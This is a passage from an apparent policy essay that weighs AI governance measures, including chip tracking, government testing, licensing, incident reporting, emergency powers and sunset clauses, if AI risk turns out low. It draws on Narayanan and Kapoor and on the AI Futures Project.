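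If AI progress stalled, keeping chips out of China could become almost worthless, because older chips and published models would be nearly as good as anything new. It would also be worth little if Nvidia is right that China already has ample capacity. Chip owners would still have some use for the monitoring technology. According to Infobae, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. The same article reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that a signal from the chip is the cheapest way to verify its location. A government that required only this signal would therefore add little to what some owners already run.

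**Testing and licensing.** Government testers would still have plenty to do if AI risk turned out low, because agencies buy AI systems and often can't tell whether they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, so a minimal CAISI would cover its $26 million cost by making that spending 0.03 per cent more effective. But its staff would have to check the systems agencies buy, and someone who tests whether a model can help make a nerve agent isn't automatically good at checking a benefits chatbot.

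Testers can also show that an alarm is false. If AI is safe but officials don't know it, they may restrict it anyway, as Commerce did in June. Suppose good tests would have cut that 18-day suspension to six days, the model earned $20 million a day, and such an alarm comes once every ten years. The tests would then save an average of $24 million a year, almost enough to pay for the minimal CAISI. That overstates the benefit to society, because customers of a suspended model can buy from other companies. The savings also depend on officials acting on the test results.

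Requiring a licence to release a model would not be worthwhile if AI risk turned out low. Licences are meant to delay or stop dangerous models, so in that case the delays would bring almost no benefit. Licensing also fails a stricter definition of a no-regret policy that the IPCC mentions, which rules out policies that block better choices later by locking a system in, because it gives established developers a reason to defend the rules that keep out newcomers.

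**Incident reporting.** If AI risk turned out low, California's narrow duty would bring little benefit, because the state would be paying for an office that received almost no reports. A wider duty that includes break-ins, major outages and large-scale fraud would cost more but remain useful. If companies file 500 reports a year, as in the earlier example, and spend 40 hours on each at $200 an hour, they pay $4 million, and the state pays one analyst. The duty would pay for itself if the warnings saved other businesses a little over $4 million a year. Preventing one break-in at a large company could save that much.

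The evidence for that benefit is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals use AI, and that the public AI Incident Database depends on which failures journalists choose to cover. This lack of data is a reason to collect reports, but it also means nobody can say how many incidents the reports would prevent.

If no model ever needs stopping, every use of an emergency power to stop one is a mistake. A new power would then help only if it replaced cruder ones and shortened the mistaken shutdowns. Shutdown drills would still be useful, because services also fail for ordinary reasons.

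### What the sceptics would accept

Narayanan and Kapoor sort ways of making society more resilient to AI into four groups and call the first three "no regret":

- protecting democratic foundations, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and skill, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, and more technical experts in government
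- defending against harm directly, with early warning systems, reports of adverse events, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers
- spreading the technology and its oversight, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one

They recommend the fourth group only cautiously, because those measures would make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also conflict with some of the measures that keep future restrictions possible, since a government can't recall published weights.

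"AI as Normal Technology" supports incident reporting and building governments' skill in testing AI, but its list of measures includes nothing in favour of emergency powers. It rejects export controls on chips and licences to build or release models. It argues that such limits will become impractical as training gets cheaper, and that they leave society dependent on a few models. A flaw in one of those models would then affect everyone who used it, as flaws in Microsoft Windows did when worms exploited them in the 2000s. Cheaper training also makes data centres less practical to monitor, which counts against compute reporting as a long-term tool.

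A year later, after Mythos Preview, Kapoor and Narayanan were somewhat more flexible in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They describe chip controls as a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree, though they think open models and paid access to leading ones keep the public at most a few months behind. They also rank voluntary tests before release as fairly mild, because early results could give defenders time to prepare. They consider a measure more drastic the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, all of which the June order did.

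Their main opponents are the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems that soon automate AI research. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting speculative risks in a separate category and giving them low priority. Even so, in November 2025 the two sides published a list of points they agree on, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Both also want governments to employ people who can follow the industry and watch for rapid progress that a company keeps secret.

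The shared list contains no chip tracking, licensing or emergency powers, and it gives no costs. A measure that opponents agree on makes sense under different views of the future, but both sides could be overestimating its benefits, as the engineers did with insulation.

Winter and Bullock write that their measures "would mostly be redundant" if progress levels off and transformative AI is clearly not coming. The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor claim a wider benefit for transparency and government expertise, mainly because they have a different purpose in mind. Winter and Bullock want to prepare governments for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, while Narayanan and Kapoor also count protection against everyday fraud and hacking. Measures that Congress designs around catastrophe, such as a reporting duty limited to mass deaths, would indeed be mostly redundant in that case.

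If both camps want these measures, why hasn't Congress adopted them? Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the federal government has taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers. They blame a weak state, since resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to pass budgets, and American government now has too many points at which someone can block action. By contrast, a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the firms that create the risk.

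This corresponds to a low γ, where institutions fail to pursue a real benefit. The other two explanations are also plausible. Companies may bear hidden costs, such as the time of the few engineers who understand an incident, and supporters may expect too much from reports that officials don't read. Trials would help to settle this. EPIC (2025) recommends that energy programmes start with a small sample and an independent evaluation before they expand. AI laws already offer a rough trial, because the EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and SB 53 mostly doesn't. Before Congress chooses a definition, an evaluator could compare what officials learned under each and what the reports cost.

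### Ending a measure that nobody needs

A measure with a small net cost is a poor no-regret measure if it lasts forever. Suppose a compute register costs $3.5 million a year and turns out to be useless. If Congress has a 5 per cent chance of repealing it in any year, it will last 20 years on average and cost $70 million. If it instead expires every five years unless renewed, and Congress has an even chance of renewing it out of habit each time, it will last ten years on average and cost $35 million.

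A sunset clause can also end a useful measure. If Congress has an 80 per cent chance of renewing a valuable programme each time, the programme has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two renewals. One programme required high-risk chemical plants to report their stocks of dangerous substances and admit security inspectors. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it in July 2023, but it lapsed after one senator blocked a quick vote.

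Other expiry dates have had little effect. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 as a temporary law and has renewed it more than 50 times. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Officials argue for renewing powers that police and security agencies use every day, and the people who would benefit from ending those powers are harder to organise.

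Some technology controls have ended even though they had no expiry date. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages. Courts and presidents eventually ended most of this, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The June order against Anthropic's models and the Biden administration's compute reporting had no expiry date either, and both ended within two years. In each case, powerful companies or a new president wanted the measure gone.

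Expert staff are much easier to lose. To save about $20 million a year, Congress in 1995 closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science for more than two decades. The office had no power over anyone, so few people outside Congress had a strong reason to defend it. That is a worrying precedent for CAISI, because testing capacity does best in the table and takes longest to rebuild.

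Expiry dates should therefore be shortest for the measures with the highest m. An emergency power could lapse after three years unless Congress votes to keep it, while a testing body could have permanent funding and a review every five years. A reporting duty falls between the two. When it ends, officials should have to delete the detailed records, which could otherwise leak after they had stopped being useful. Before each renewal, the agency could publish how many reports it received and which decisions they changed.

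The review would also need a way to decide whether AI risk has turned out low. Winter and Bullock's concession applies once it "becomes clear" that transformative systems are not on the horizon, and people could reasonably argue about that for years. The two camps behind the Asterisk essay say they are working together on measures of progress that would help distinguish the futures they each expect. If they succeed, Congress could write those measures into a review clause before anyone knows which camp the results will support.
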